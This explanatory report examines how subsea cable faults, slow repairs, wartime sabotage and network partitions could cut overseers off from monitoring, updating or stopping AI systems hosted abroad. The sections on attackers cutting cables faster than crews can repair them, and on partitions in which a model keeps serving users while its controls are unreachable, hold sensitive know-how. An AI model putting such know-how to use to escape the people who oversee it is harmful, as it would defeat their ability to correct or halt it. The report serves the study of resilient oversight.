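# Subsea Cable Failures and the Oversight of AI Systems Hosted Abroad

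## What does it take to oversee an AI system that runs in another country?

Large AI models run on servers in data centres, and people reach them over a network. Someone in Nairobi who asks a chatbot a question may get the answer from machines in Virginia, while the company that trained the model has its offices somewhere else. A model that works this way is a hosted AI system. Its overseers are the people and organisations responsible for watching, correcting or stopping it. They usually include the developer, often the organisation that uses the system, and sometimes a regulator.

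When overseers and servers are on opposite sides of a sea, the connection between them depends mostly on subsea cables, and a cable fails somewhere in the world several times a week. Could the overseers still do their job if their cables failed, or if an attack hit the data centre? There is no documented case of a cable cut leaving a dangerous AI system running beyond its overseers' reach. Cable faults, cloud outages and strikes on data centres are on record, but their effect on oversight is largely inferred from how the systems work.

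### Where the parts of a hosted system sit

A model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, have to be on the machines that compute its answers. Everything else can be elsewhere. The logs (records of requests, answers and errors) and the login system, which checks who someone is and what they may do, can be on another continent. Administrators can work from any country that lets them connect.

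Providers' documents show that this scattering is ordinary. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes an option for business and university customers who want the model to run near them. The model can run on processors in the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, but login checks, request routing and analytics may still happen outside the chosen region. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes one setting for where the model runs, which by default allows any available geography, and another for where data is stored, which offers only the United States.

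Stark and Wilkie (2026), in *Sovereign 2.0*, argue that the location of servers does little to determine who controls them. A service can run inside a country's borders and still rely on a foreign login provider, send its logs to a monitoring company abroad and need remote support staff in a third country. They list four things that an organisation can lose in a disruption: the authority to decide, the ability to operate the system, the evidence of what the system did, and control of the cryptographic keys that secure it. Their design analysis is not based on a field test, but the OpenAI and Anthropic documents support its basic point.

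### Monitor, update and stop

Oversight comes down to three functions, and each places a different load on the network.

To monitor the system, the overseer needs to receive records of requests and answers from the data centre, or at least alerts about suspicious ones. A service with a million conversations an hour, each leaving ten kilobytes of text, would produce about 22 megabits per second, which a good household connection could carry. If software in the data centre screens the traffic and forwards only alerts, the overseer needs much less bandwidth.

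Updating the system means sending data to it rather than receiving data from it. A new setting or permission takes a few kilobytes, but new weights for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take a terabyte. Sending a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

An overseer can stop the system by shutting down its machines, withdrawing the permissions they run under, or cutting off its users. The command is so small that almost any working connection could carry it. But the overseer also needs a valid login, a control system at the far end that will accept the command, and a reply. Without the reply, the overseer cannot tell whether the command failed to arrive or the confirmation failed to come back.

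Some laws require companies to keep a stop function, but a regulator may have the legal right to order a shutdown and no connection through which anyone could carry it out. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes a similar distinction for whole countries. It separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, decide what to do, validate the decision and act on it. Cruzes works for Ciena, a network equipment maker that has an interest in the conclusion that networks matter, but the distinction does not depend on that conclusion.

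### Control plane and data plane

Cloud providers split their services into a control plane, which handles administration, and a data plane, which does the work for users. A hotel with electronic locks is divided in a similar way. Reception, the control plane, issues and cancels key cards and assigns rooms. The door locks, the data plane, open for any valid card. If the connection between reception and the locks fails, guests can still get into their rooms, but reception can no longer shut out a guest whose card should stop working.

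Amazon's *Control planes and data planes* describes the same split in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Launching a virtual machine and requesting a description of one are both control plane actions, while the running machine belongs to the data plane. AWS keeps data planes simpler than control planes so that they are less likely to fail. A hosted AI system therefore answers users through the data plane, while most updates and stops, and some monitoring, go through the control plane.

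The two planes can also be far apart. AWS groups its data centres by area into regions, and most of its services have a control plane in every region. AWS's *Global services* lists the exceptions, which include account management and the system for logins and permissions. That system has one control plane for all commercial regions, in Northern Virginia, and each region holds a read-only copy of its data. If regions lose contact with one another, AWS expects existing logins to keep working in most situations, but customers might be unable to add, change or remove permissions.

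*Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a guide on AWS's customer forum, re:Post, recommends that customers build for static stability, which means that a system keeps running as normal, without needing any change, while something it depends on is unavailable. This is desirable for a hospital's booking system, but it can be a problem for an overseer who needs to halt a model, because a service built to keep running without its controls will also keep answering when nobody can reach those controls.

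### Four layouts

How much a cable cut matters to an overseer depends on which parts are on which side of it. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Layout | Where the model runs | What has to cross a border | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Home-run model, users abroad | The developer's country | Users' requests and the answers | The developer, from home |
| (b) Developer's model in a foreign data centre | The region that it serves | Logs to the overseer; updates and stop commands to the model | The developer or the cloud host |
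| (c) Model acting on systems in a third country | Anywhere | The model's actions and their results | Whoever runs the model; the owner of the target system can block it |
| (d) Downloaded weights run by someone else | Wherever that person has servers | Possibly nothing | Whoever runs the servers |

In layout (a), a cut mainly causes people abroad to lose service, and the developer can still see and stop the model. But customers are overseers too, and a customer who has given an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) a long job may be unable to see what it is doing while it keeps working.

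Layout (b) is the one where a cut could shut out the developer but leave users connected, since the users are on the model's side of the water. The developer may offer the service itself, as in OpenAI's arrangement for the Emirates, or a cloud host may run the model on the developer's behalf. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, works the second way. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that its own team runs in every region where Bedrock operates, and developers have no access to those accounts, the logs or the customers' prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some business customers. The records stay in the region that processed the request, and AWS does not pass them to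 Anthropic. AWS staff may review what automated checks flag, and AWS may suspend customers who break the rules. Monitoring such a model therefore depends on the link between the region and AWS's reviewers, wherever they work, and hardly at all on a cable between the region and Anthropic's offices.

Layout (c) is common in a mild form. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* warns that when Claude works with a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive, that service processes data on its own infrastructure, possibly outside the United States. If the cable between model and target fails, the model's actions no longer reach the target, which is a crude protection. But a script the model has already left on the target machine will keep running, and a cut elsewhere may separate the overseer from the model while the path to the target stays open.

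In layout (d) the developer has published the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The developer may never have had a way to monitor or stop a given copy, in which case a cable cut doesn't reduce the developer's oversight. A host can still do some monitoring if it chooses. AWS retains flagged traffic to OpenAI models on Bedrock for up to 30 days, except for four models whose weights OpenAI has published.

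### How subsea cables carry the traffic

TeleGeography, a telecommunications data company, counts 596 submarine cable systems in service. In each one, lasers send billions of pulses of light a second through glass fibres about as thin as a human hair to receivers at the far end. Layers of metal and plastic surround the fibres, often with steel wire added near the shore, but for most of its length the cable is only as wide as a garden hose. Light fades with distance, so long routes have sealed amplifiers, called repeaters, that boost the signal every 50 to 100 kilometres or so. The repeaters get their electricity from equipment on land, through a conductor in the cable. At each end, the cable comes ashore at a landing station, where it joins the land network. If a landing station is lost, the cable can stop carrying traffic even if it is undamaged along the whole seabed.

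These cables carry over 99% of the data that moves between continents, according to both TeleGeography and the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. That figure excludes traffic within a continent, where an overseer in Paris may reach a data centre in Frankfurt entirely over land. Cables dominate because they cost less and carry more than satellites. TeleGeography estimates that moving a unit of data by cable costs 2,800 times less than by satellite, and the gap would still be wide if that estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Satellites serve as an emergency backup for essential uses, and a stop command is small enough to be sent this way.

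The companies that host AI models also have a large stake in the cables. A few content providers use 74% of the world's international capacity, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are major investors in new systems.

### Rerouting, degraded links and partitions

When a cable fails, internet traffic can usually take another route. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If a route disappears, networks withdraw its announcement and send traffic over the remaining routes. *SPARC* (2026) tested a related case, the loss of a whole site, with addresses announced from 32 data centres on six continents. Traffic moved to sites that still announced the addresses, and the delay rose by at most 20 milliseconds for over half of the addresses observed.

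A detour adds delay in proportion to its length. Light travels through fibre at roughly 204,000 kilometres a second, so each extra 102 kilometres of route adds a millisecond to a round trip, and a detour of 5,000 kilometres adds about 50 milliseconds. Congestion can add more delay than the extra distance does, because the diverted traffic has to share the remaining capacity.

The result is a degraded link, which still works but is slower or has less capacity. For an overseer this is mainly a nuisance. Sending a terabyte of new weights may become impractical and detailed logs may arrive late, but a stop command should still get through, perhaps after a few attempts.

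Rerouting needs a surviving route, and routes that look separate on paper may not be. In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) examined 68 cable systems in twelve intercontinental corridors and measured how often two cables in the same corridor have landing points inside one coastal zone of 25 kilometres' radius. This was true of 31% of pairs across the Atlantic, 81% in the Red Sea corridor, and 100% between India and the Gulf, though that last corridor has only six pairs. Cables that land near each other may still take different paths across the ocean, and the test also flags about one in ten pairs from different corridors. But it flagged ten of the eleven pairs recorded as damaged in the same event in 2024, so the overlap seems to indicate a real risk.

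If every route fails, the result is a partition, in which two parts of a network lose all contact but each may go on working. In layout (b), the model could keep serving its region from its own data plane while the developer could neither see nor change anything. Partitions can also be partial, because a hosted system connects more than two places. An overseer in Paris might still reach servers in the Gulf after those servers have lost contact with a login control plane in Virginia. That overseer could watch the model, and perhaps shut down its machines, but might be unable to withdraw anyone's permission to use it.

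## How often do subsea cables break, and how long do repairs take?

The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an association of cable owners, ship operators and manufacturers, keeps the main global record of cable faults. According to ITU, it counted over 170 repairs in 2025, or a little more than three a week. Over the longer run, ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), the source of the 99% figure above, gives a total of 150 to 200 faults a year. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) uses an average of about 200.

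About 1.6 million kilometres of subsea cable are in service, with roughly one fault a year for every 8,000 to 9,400 kilometres. The rate per kilometre has been falling, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene*, a summary of an expert discussion. But the network is growing, and Constable and colleagues expect 36% more repairs a year by 2040.

The risk of a fault varies widely by location. Nearly all faults happen in shallow water or near the shore, and fewer than 5% of repairs are deeper than 5,000 metres. According to ICPC data, the Asia-Pacific accounts for over 40% of the world's repairs, while Constable and colleagues put Southeast Asia alone at slightly more than half. These shares don't fit together well, but both place Asia far ahead of other regions. Fishing in the East China Sea with nets held in place by anchors, which can sink three metres into soft mud, causes about 15%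 of the world's faults.

ITU attributes over 80% of faults to human activity, mostly fishing and dragged anchors. Elsewhere, the same report gives a range of 40% to 70%, and its breakdown by cause lists fishing at 40% and anchors at 25%. Faults with no established cause may explain the gap. Vessel tracking has also shown that anchors caused many faults that the industry used to blame on fishing. Accidents are the main cause in all of these estimates, and most affect one cable at a time.

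A fault doesn't always stop traffic. About half of all faults are shunt faults, in which damaged insulation lets the electric current that powers the repeaters leak into the sea. The fibres are intact and can keep carrying traffic as long as the repeaters get enough power. So the number of faults that break a fibre is probably closer to 100 a year than 200.

### What a repair involves

ITU divides a repair into seven phases.

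| Phase | What happens | Typical time | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Engineers on land send light down the fibre, time its reflections and test the power supply | 1–3 days | A shunt fault, whose position may be uncertain by kilometres |
| Mobilising | The repair company finds a ship, loads spare cable and obtains approvals | 3–5 days | Other faults in the queue, permits, customs |
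| Transit | The ship sails to the fault | 2–5 days | Distance: over 10 days to remote areas |
| Recovery | The crew lifts the cable with a hook or an underwater robot and cuts out the damaged part | Hours to several days | Deep water, deep burial, earthquakes |
| Jointing | Technicians splice in new cable | 1–3 days | Bad weather, cables with many fibres |
| Reburial | The crew lowers the cable and buries it, usually with an underwater robot | 1–2 days | A hard seabed, which may need rocks on top |
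| Testing | Engineers check the signal and restore service | Under 1 day | Power problems |

If nothing goes wrong and the ship never has to wait, the phases add up to between eight days and about three weeks. The table's figure for transit may be too low, since Constable and colleagues cite ICPC data showing an average voyage of seven to eight days.

Jointing depends heavily on the weather. A repair usually needs two joints, one at each end of the new piece, and the ship has to hold its position for 24 hours or more to make each one. In rough seas the crew cannot work safely on deck, and a typhoon or monsoon season can stop work for weeks.

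Crews can normally raise a cable quickly in shallow water, but some recoveries are slow and incomplete. After the 2011 earthquake off Japan, one crew needed more than ten days to raise a cable that the earthquake had probably buried, and had to abandon 42 kilometres of it, with a repeater, on the seabed.

### Why the mean is so much longer than the median

The first three phases, which come before any work on the cable itself, should take 6 to 13 days according to the table, but the wait is often much longer. ITU reports that the mean time to begin a repair rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 days in 2024. However, the same report later gives a median of 8.0 days and a mean of 22.7 across 3,053 repair records from 140 countries.

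The lower figures pool the years 2007 to 2024, while the 50 days is for 2024 alone, which explains most of the difference. Most of the rise in delays probably came late in the period. If the yearly mean had climbed steadily from 20 days in 2012 to 50 in 2024, it would have averaged 35 days over those 13 years. With a similar number of repairs each year, the mean for all 18 years would then be at least 25 days, even if every repair before 2012 had begun immediately, but the actual mean is 22.7 days. The two series may also measure slightly different things, because ITU describes one as the time until a repair begins and the other as the time until a ship mobilises.

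In the pooled data, long delays raise the mean wait before a repair begins to 22.7 days, well above the median of 8. Half of the repairs began within 8 days, so their average wait was at most 8 days. The slower half must therefore have waited at least 37 days on average (twice 22.7, minus 8), which means it accounts for over 80% of the total waiting time.

ITU attributes the gap to extreme outliers, but a more plausible cause is that several hundred repairs each waited a few months. Digital Watch mentions one delay of 947 days, which would add only 0.3 days to the mean of 3,053 records. Nearly 50 delays of that length would be needed to produce the whole gap.

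An overseer who prepares for the median would therefore be unprepared in about half of all cases. A backup connection that the overseer can afford for ten days may cover the typical wait for a ship, but not always the repair that follows, and it would end long before the slow repairs began. However, a long wait for a ship does not always mean a long outage. Owners have less reason to hurry to repair a shunt fault that leaves traffic flowing, and some of the longest waits may be for such faults.

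### Permits and the Indigo-West repair

ITU attributes the extra weeks of delay mainly to permit rules, because the number of repairs and the number of ships both stayed about the same. A ship may need approval from telecoms, port, environmental, customs and defence authorities before it can work in a country's waters.

Some countries also apply cabotage rules, which reserve coastal shipping for vessels under the national flag. A foreign repair ship must then get a waiver or even change its flag. Indonesia has such rules, and Malaysia has them but permanently exempts cable ships. Other obstacles include crew visas, import duties on spare cable and, in India, a corporate bond. A few countries ask repair ships for notice or a permit just to cross their exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. ITU considers this inconsistent with international law.

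The comparison between countries supports ITU's view. In 2024, repairs in British waters began after about 8 days on average, compared with 50 worldwide, and Britain authorises repair ships in advance. But Britain also has cable depots close by, so its permit system can't be the only reason repairs start sooner there.

The argument from stable ship numbers is also weaker than it looks, because old ships spend more time in dock and ships laying new cable are not available for repairs. The source of the data has an interest in the answer, since ICPC (2026) states that the ICPC compiles its comparison of repair times to encourage governments to speed up permits. The ICPC releases the report only on request, with the data in aggregate, which makes it hard for outsiders to test other explanations.

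Permits and ships can both delay the same repair, as they did for the Indigo-West cable between Perth and Singapore. GSL, a network operator that uses the cable, recorded the dates in its incident log, *Indigo-West Submarine Cable System Fault (Perth to Singapore)* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | The cable fails about 725 km from Singapore, and GSL's traffic switches to other routes |
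| 5 December | The permit process with Indonesia begins, with about 45 days expected; the ship is due to be free in mid-January |
| 19 January 2026 | Planned departure of the ship from Batam, Indonesia |
| 23 January | Planned start of the repair |
| 28 January | GSL reports that the repair is complete |

The whole process took 56 days. Under the December schedule, the ship would leave port after 47 days and the repair itself would take about a week. The planned wait of 51 days before work began is close to the global mean for 2024.

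To shorten this repair much, the owners would have needed both a faster permit and a ship that was available sooner. An instant permit alone would have saved only a few days, because the ship was not free until mid-January. An idle ship in Batam would have saved no more, because it would have had to wait for the permit.

By the time the crew finished, the cable had two more faults. The first, on 17 December, was close to the beach at Perth and broke some of the fibres. The second, on 2 January, was in Indonesian waters, where the repair company was again applying for permits and waiting for a ship. It did not expect to finish that repair until 6 April, 94 days after the damage. The second fault was a shunt fault that broke no fibres, which fits the suspicion that some very long waits involve less urgent damage.

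GSL's customers in Australia had slower connections to Southeast Asia and Europe, but no loss of contact appears in the log. An overseer in the same position would have had a degraded link for those eight weeks.

### The ships and who pays for them

About 70 ships in the world can repair a subsea cable, according to ITU, but many of them mainly lay new cable and others are too old for regular service. Only 20 to 25 work mainly on repairs. This is consistent with ITU's lists of contracts, which include 24 ships, or the equivalent of 22 full-time ships because some are available for only part of the year.

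Cable owners pay for these ships in two main ways. In a cooperative maintenance zone, the owners in a region share the cost of ships and spare cable and follow common rules on who gets help first. Under a private agreement, each owner contracts separately with a repair company. Both usually charge a fixed yearly fee to keep ships on standby, plus the running costs of each repair. The company may also hire its ships out for other work when no cable needs mending.

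The location of repair ships matters as much as their number. The Asia-Pacific has about 40% of the active ships, and North America, Europe and the North Atlantic together have another 40%. The South Atlantic, Africa and the Pacific islands share about 13%. Africa's only permanent repair ship is based in Cape Town and needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent. A fault in the North Atlantic usually takes 3 to 5 days to repair, but a similar one off West Africa may take 12 to 18. Ships on standby in the Yokohama zone, which covers much of East Asia, normally reach a fault within 24 to 48 hours.

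The fleet is also ageing. Many repair ships date from the 1980s and 1990s. Old ships need extra maintenance, which cuts the time they are available by 15% to 20%. Constable and colleagues calculate that 15 repair ships will need replacing by 2040, and that Asia may need at least five more. They estimate that these 20 ships would cost about $3 billion. A new ship takes three to five years to design and build.

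The short contracts that owners sign discourage that investment. They usually last five years, while a ship should last 40, so lenders can't be sure a new ship will keep earning money. The Yokohama zone once used 15-year contracts, and its ship operators borrowed against them to buy new vessels. After the zone shortened its contracts to five years, banks became reluctant to lend, and the operators kept their old ships longer.

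Keeping a repair ship on call is expensive even when it is idle. Constable and colleagues estimate the fixed costs of an older ship at $14 million to $16 million a year. In their industry survey, half of the cable owners were willing to pay more for shorter queues or faster repairs, while 30% were not. These shares are rough because the survey had only 62 respondents, including some who were not cable owners, but they suggest that the number of ships partly reflects what owners are willing to pay.

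### When several cables fail at once

Suppose one ship serves a region and three cables fail on the same day. Each repair takes a ship seven days, including the voyage, and the permits are ready. The ship restores the first cable on day 7, the second on day 14 and the third on day 21. The average outage is 14 days, twice what each repair takes on its own. A second ship would restore the last cable by day 14 and cut the average to about nine days. With three ships, all the cables would be back in a week.

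If those cables were the only routes to the data centre, the partition would end on day 7, when the first cable was repaired, and the link would be degraded until day 21. But an overseer whose provider had capacity only on the third cable might have to wait until day 21 to reconnect.

The order of repairs usually depends on the cable owners and the maintenance agreement. ITU notes that at busy times ships often go first to the routes with the most traffic or commercial value. Under that practice, a cable gets no priority for being needed to supervise an AI system.

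Queues also form when faults arrive one at a time. If they arrive at random and one ship handles them in order, with seven days for each, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a repair starts:

wait = 7 days × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of the time that the ship is busy. The average wait is 3.5 days if the ship is busy half the time, 14 days at 80%, and over 31 days at 90%. In Southeast Asia, according to Constable and colleagues, repair ships are often busy more than 80% to 90% of the time. Real waits there should be shorter than the formula gives, because the region has several ships that can cover for one another. But waits still rise steeply as the ships get busier, so a few more faults, or one ship in dock, can add weeks.

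Neighbouring zones sometimes lend each other ships. In 2013, when every ship in the Southeast Asian zone was busy, a cable owner got one from the Yokohama zone. ITU estimates that this kind of help typically saves 10 to 14 days.

### What the advisory body recommends

The advisory body asks governments to publish their permit rules and deadlines, handle repairs separately from new cables, and name one office as the contact for cable companies. It also recommends that governments approve repair ships and crews before a fault occurs, and consider exempting them from cabotage rules and their equipment from customs duties.

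The main proposals for the industry are longer contracts, shared ships and spares, and small teams for shallow water, where large cable ships can't go. Some evidence supports the last proposal. In February 2023 a ship's anchor cut four cables near Shantou, China, in less than 15 metres of water. The repair company had already arranged to hire local vessels. It had a barge at the site a week later and restored all four cables within three weeks.

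The body also wants governments and companies to exchange anonymous data on faults and delays, which would make it easier to test the claim that permits are the main problem. But all the recommendations are voluntary, and they will do little for regions without ships unless somebody pays for more ships. The Indigo-West schedule suggests that faster permits would sometimes just lead to a longer wait for a ship.

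### Repairs in wartime

The advisory body dealt mainly with accidents, and ITU acknowledges that analysts have noticed how little its recommendations address deliberate damage. Nikolich and Gallo (2026) argue in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* that an attacker can disrupt global communications just by damaging cables in several places faster than crews can repair them.

An attacker could cut cables in one region faster than the repair ships there could fix them. If three ships serve the region and each repairs one cable every seven days, they can restore three cables a week. An attacker who cuts four a week would leave one more cable out of service each week. If each of the world's 22 full-time repair ships repaired one cable a week, they could in theory repair 22, far more than the three or four that normally fail, but a ship based in Brest would need weeks to reach Taiwan.

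Nikolich and Gallo list several conditions besides location that determine whether a repair ship can go, including its flag, its legal owner, a trained crew, spare parts and insurance for a conflict zone. Insurance could be a particular problem because the ship has to stay almost still for a day or more at each joint, which makes it an easy target. An owner without cover would probably keep the ship in port.

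American officials worry most about who owns the repair companies in the Pacific. One of the three companies that serve the Yokohama zone is S.B. Submarine Systems of Shanghai, which is majority-owned by a Chinese state-controlled group and has repaired Google's and Meta's cables. Nikolich and Gallo point out that in a war over Taiwan, China could refuse to send the company's ships and would not need to sabotage anything. Repairs in the region would not all stop, because ITU also lists four ships under a private agreement for the Asia-Pacific, though they would also need insurance and safe access.

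The United States has had no government-operated repair ship since 2025, when the Navy deactivated its cable ship, *Zeus*, after four decades of service. Nikolich and Gallo want Congress to increase funding for the Cable Security Fleet, a federal programme that supports privately owned cable ships, and to create a federal authority with emergency powers to decide which cables are repaired first. Such an authority would address a gap, because commercial contracts determine the order of repairs and have no obvious way to favour a military or safety need.

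The EU's 2025 action plan on cable security, quoted by Constable and colleagues, concluded that Europe's repair ships could not cope with simultaneous attacks in different seas. India, Japan and Australia are also looking at ways to secure their own repair capacity. But ships ordered now would not be ready for several years, and repairs also require specialized parts and workers. Four manufacturers make over 95% of the world's subsea cable equipment, and a custom-made repeater or length of cable can take months to arrive. According to the ITU, fewer than 1,000 specialists worldwide are fully qualified in one standard jointing method. A long campaign of attacks could use up the spares and exhaust the crews even if every repair ship stayed safe.

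An attacker's ships can attract attention when they approach cables. In spring 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States tracked and disrupted a Russian exercise that simulated an attack on the two cables to Svalbard. Even an attacker who keeps ahead of repairs may not cut an overseer off, since one surviving route is probably enough for a stop command. To create a lasting partition, the attacker would have to cut every route, including any over land or by satellite, and then cut each cable again soon after a crew restored it. That would be very hard across the North Atlantic, where there are many cables and repair ships are close by, but much easier against a place with two cables and a repair ship ten days away.

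## What has happened to connections when cables were cut?

The effect of a cut depends mostly on how many other routes a place has. In recent years, cuts have slowed connections in well-connected regions, removed much of some countries' capacity, and almost isolated islands served by one or two cables. No incident report describes an AI system that its overseers could no longer reach. But the reports record how much of the ordinary network survived, and overseers would have had to use the same network.

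### Slower connections

On the morning of 24 February 2024, the AAE-1, EIG and Seacom/TGN-EA cable systems failed in the Red Sea. A cut the previous December had already weakened EIG. Sahoo and Acharya replayed public records of route changes for the hour around the failures. The largest network they followed that depended on AAE-1 kept withdrawing routes for the whole hour, so its traffic did not move to new paths all at once. An overseer on such a network would probably have had dropped sessions and failed logins before the connection stabilised.

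At least two more cables broke near Jeddah in September 2025, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Undersea Cables Cut in the Red Sea* reported disrupted internet access in Asia and the Middle East. Microsoft told customers of Azure, its cloud service, that it had moved their traffic to other routes. Connections stayed up, but data that normally crossed the Middle East took longer to arrive. Companies also run AI models on Azure, so this is probably the closest recorded case to a cable cut affecting hosted AI systems. An overseer on the far side of the Red Sea from such a system would have had a slower connection to it.

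In November 2024 two Baltic cables broke about 18 hours apart. One was BCS East–West, between Lithuania and Sweden, and the other was C-Lion1, between Finland and Germany. All four countries have other cables or land routes, and none lost its internet connection.

Syria has far fewer routes, but it also coped with the loss of one cable. At 18:51 UTC on 14 June 2026 it lost the use of the Aletar cable to Alexandria in Egypt. Madory, in *Syrian Subsea Cable Link Downed in Latest Act of Telecom Sabotage*, measured a 22% fall in traffic to Syria. Syrian addresses stayed reachable throughout, because the state operator's traffic shifted to companies in Cyprus, Jordan and Italy. According to Arab News' *Syria restores internet traffic via Tartus-Alexandria cable after ‘sabotage’* (2026), the operator used a 239-kilometre cable to Cyprus and another line through Turkey. Tom's Hardware's *Undersea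 cable connecting Egypt and Syria has been cut* gives the Turkish line's capacity as one terabit per second. That is over 40,000 times what an overseer would need to receive the full text of a million conversations an hour, although the whole country had to share the line.

Aletar came back after 50 hours because the damage was on land. Photographs showed that someone had sawn through a fibre cable in a manhole, so the repair did not need a ship.

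Syria has had worse outages from cuts farther inland. In January 2025, saboteurs cut the fibre lines between Damascus and Homs, and the entire country went offline for several hours. They did it again in March. A country with several subsea cables can lose the use of all of them at once if the land lines behind them share a route. In Taiwan, an earthquake at Hualien in April 2024 disrupted networks on the island but left the international cables largely unharmed.

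### Large regional losses

On 14 March 2024, four cables (WACS, MainOne, SAT-3 and ACE) failed almost simultaneously off Côte d'Ivoire, where their routes converge. Sahoo and Acharya report an undersea rock slide as the suspected cause. Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *Bitcoin Under Stress*, count seven or eight damaged cables and 13 affected countries in West and Central Africa. By either count, this is the clearest recent case of one natural event cutting most of a region's routes at once. Google's Equiano cable, which serves some of the same countries, survived and took over part of the traffic.

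Two months later, on 12 May, SEACOM and EASSy failed together near Mtunzini in South Africa. Both cables land there and at Mombasa and Djibouti. A customer in East Africa who had bought capacity on one as a backup for the other would have lost both.

In early 2023 all five of Vietnam's international subsea cables had faults at the same time, and the country lost about three quarters of the capacity they provided. The faults were separate and accumulated while earlier ones waited for repair. Land links to neighbouring countries and the cables' surviving fibres kept Vietnam online, but connections to services abroad were slow.

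In a small country, a cable cut can affect some providers much more than others. A fibre cut near Saint Lucia on 21 June 2026 took Karib Cable, one of the island's largest providers, offline for about 20 hours. In *Natural disasters and government interference*, the network company Cloudflare's review of outages, Ohlsen (2026) found that traffic for the whole island fell by about 60%. An overseer who relied on Karib Cable would have had no connection, while one with a different provider could have kept working. A second contract might therefore be more useful than a faster line, provided that the two companies use different cables.

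### Near isolation

Tonga had one international cable, to Fiji, when the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano erupted on 15 January 2022 and broke it. A ship repaired the cable and reconnected Tonga on 22 February, 38 days later. Satellite links restored some phone calls within a few days of the eruption, but New Zealand's foreign ministry expected the first link to provide only about a tenth of the usual capacity.

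A tenth of Tonga's usual capacity was far more than a stop command would have needed. But the whole population wanted to use that link to reach relatives and organise relief, and a command sent over a congested link competes with all the other traffic unless someone has reserved capacity for it.

The Matsu islands, governed by Taiwan but close to the Chinese coast, had two main cables to Taiwan's main island. Both failed in February 2023, and the first repair took until the end of March. In the meantime, the islands used a microwave link, which sends data by radio between dishes. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) reports that, with this link, patients had trouble making doctor's appointments, and shops and hotels could no longer take orders or bookings online. Tong argues that emergency planners should therefore not treat a signal as proof that services still work.

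An overseer may be able to send a stop command over a link that is too slow for inspecting what a model has been doing. On Matsu, a microwave link that could carry a few alerts would have preserved some monitoring, but an overseer might have been unable to download full logs, or even to log in if that meant loading a large web console.

Some people on Matsu bought Chinese SIM cards and connected to mobile networks across the water. That backup works for a hotel owner, but an overseer using it would be sending logins and commands through a network controlled by another government, which may be riskier than losing contact for a few weeks.

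Government shutdowns can isolate a country for longer than most cable faults do. Iran was almost entirely offline for 88 days from 28 February 2026, and by 27 May traffic had recovered to only 40% of its earlier level. Sudan imposed ten shutdowns in April 2026 to prevent cheating in school exams, each lasting about three and a half hours. Ohlsen notes that a power failure and a deliberate shutdown leave almost identical traces in traffic data. An overseer who loses contact with a data centre abroad may therefore not know for some time whether a cable, a power station or a government is responsible.

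### What cable faults did to the Bitcoin network

The cable faults that get attention tend to be the bad ones. Wu and Neumueller tried to measure the ordinary effect of a fault by using Bitcoin, a digital currency whose payments are checked by thousands of computers around the world. They used over eight million observations from 2014 to 2025, recorded by Bitnodes, a service that regularly lists the computers, or nodes, that accept connections from outside.

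One study started with 385 reported cable faults and kept the 68 that also appeared in outage monitors or internet routing data. For each fault, it compared the number of reachable nodes within a seven-day window. In 87% of cases, the number changed by less than 5%. The mean change was -1.5% and the median was -0.4%.

The most striking figure comes from the West African cuts, when the region's reachable nodes fell by 43.6%. But the region had only five to seven nodes, so the fall represents two or three computers, which became reachable again within days. The number of nodes worldwide fell by 2.5% in the same period. That is over 400 of about 17,000 nodes, almost none of them in West Africa. Node counts evidently move by a few per cent for reasons unrelated to cables, so the method can't detect small effects.

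The study could also have missed partitions of less than an hour, because they can fall between two observations. It counts a node as reachable however slow its connection is, so it cannot measure degraded links. However, it selected faults that had left a trace in outage data, which should have favoured the more serious ones, and even most of those had little effect.

Wu and Neumueller also simulated larger failures. Their model connects 225 countries by 354 subsea links and 325 land borders. When subsea links were removed at random, between 72% and 92% of them had to fail, depending on the year, before more than 10% of countries were cut off. When the links that the most paths depend on were removed instead, losing 20% was enough. These thresholds are probably too optimistic for anyone who needs a fast connection, because the model does not account for whether the surviving links have room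 for the extra traffic.

One of Wu and Neumueller's scenarios is closer to an overseer's situation. About 64% of Bitcoin nodes hide their location with Tor, software that passes traffic through a chain of other computers. As an extreme case, Wu and Neumueller assumed that all the hidden nodes were in Tonga, which lowered the threshold for 2025 from 78% of links to 12%.

Bitcoin is resilient mainly because its nodes are in many countries and any node can replace another. An overseer, however, has to reach particular servers, which may all be in one region. The study's average of 1.5% is therefore a poor guide to the chance of losing one specific site, although most large data centres have much better connections than Tonga.

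### Separate routes that fail together

A company that wants a reliable connection usually buys a second one from a different provider. Sahoo and Acharya's landing-point test flagged ten of the eleven pairs of cables damaged together in 2024, which suggests that the second connection is often less independent of the first than it seems.

The result supports the idea that cables with a common landing zone share risks, but it does not establish a success rate of 91%. The ten pairs come from only three events, with six of them from the West African cuts. Two of the three Red Sea pairs include the cable SEA-ME-WE-5, which the paper does not include in its own description of the three systems cut that morning.

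The test missed the two Baltic cables that broke in November 2024, whose landing points are 357 kilometres apart. Investigators suspect that one ship dragged its anchor across both. Separate landing stations can't protect two cables from a ship that drags its anchor for hundreds of kilometres.

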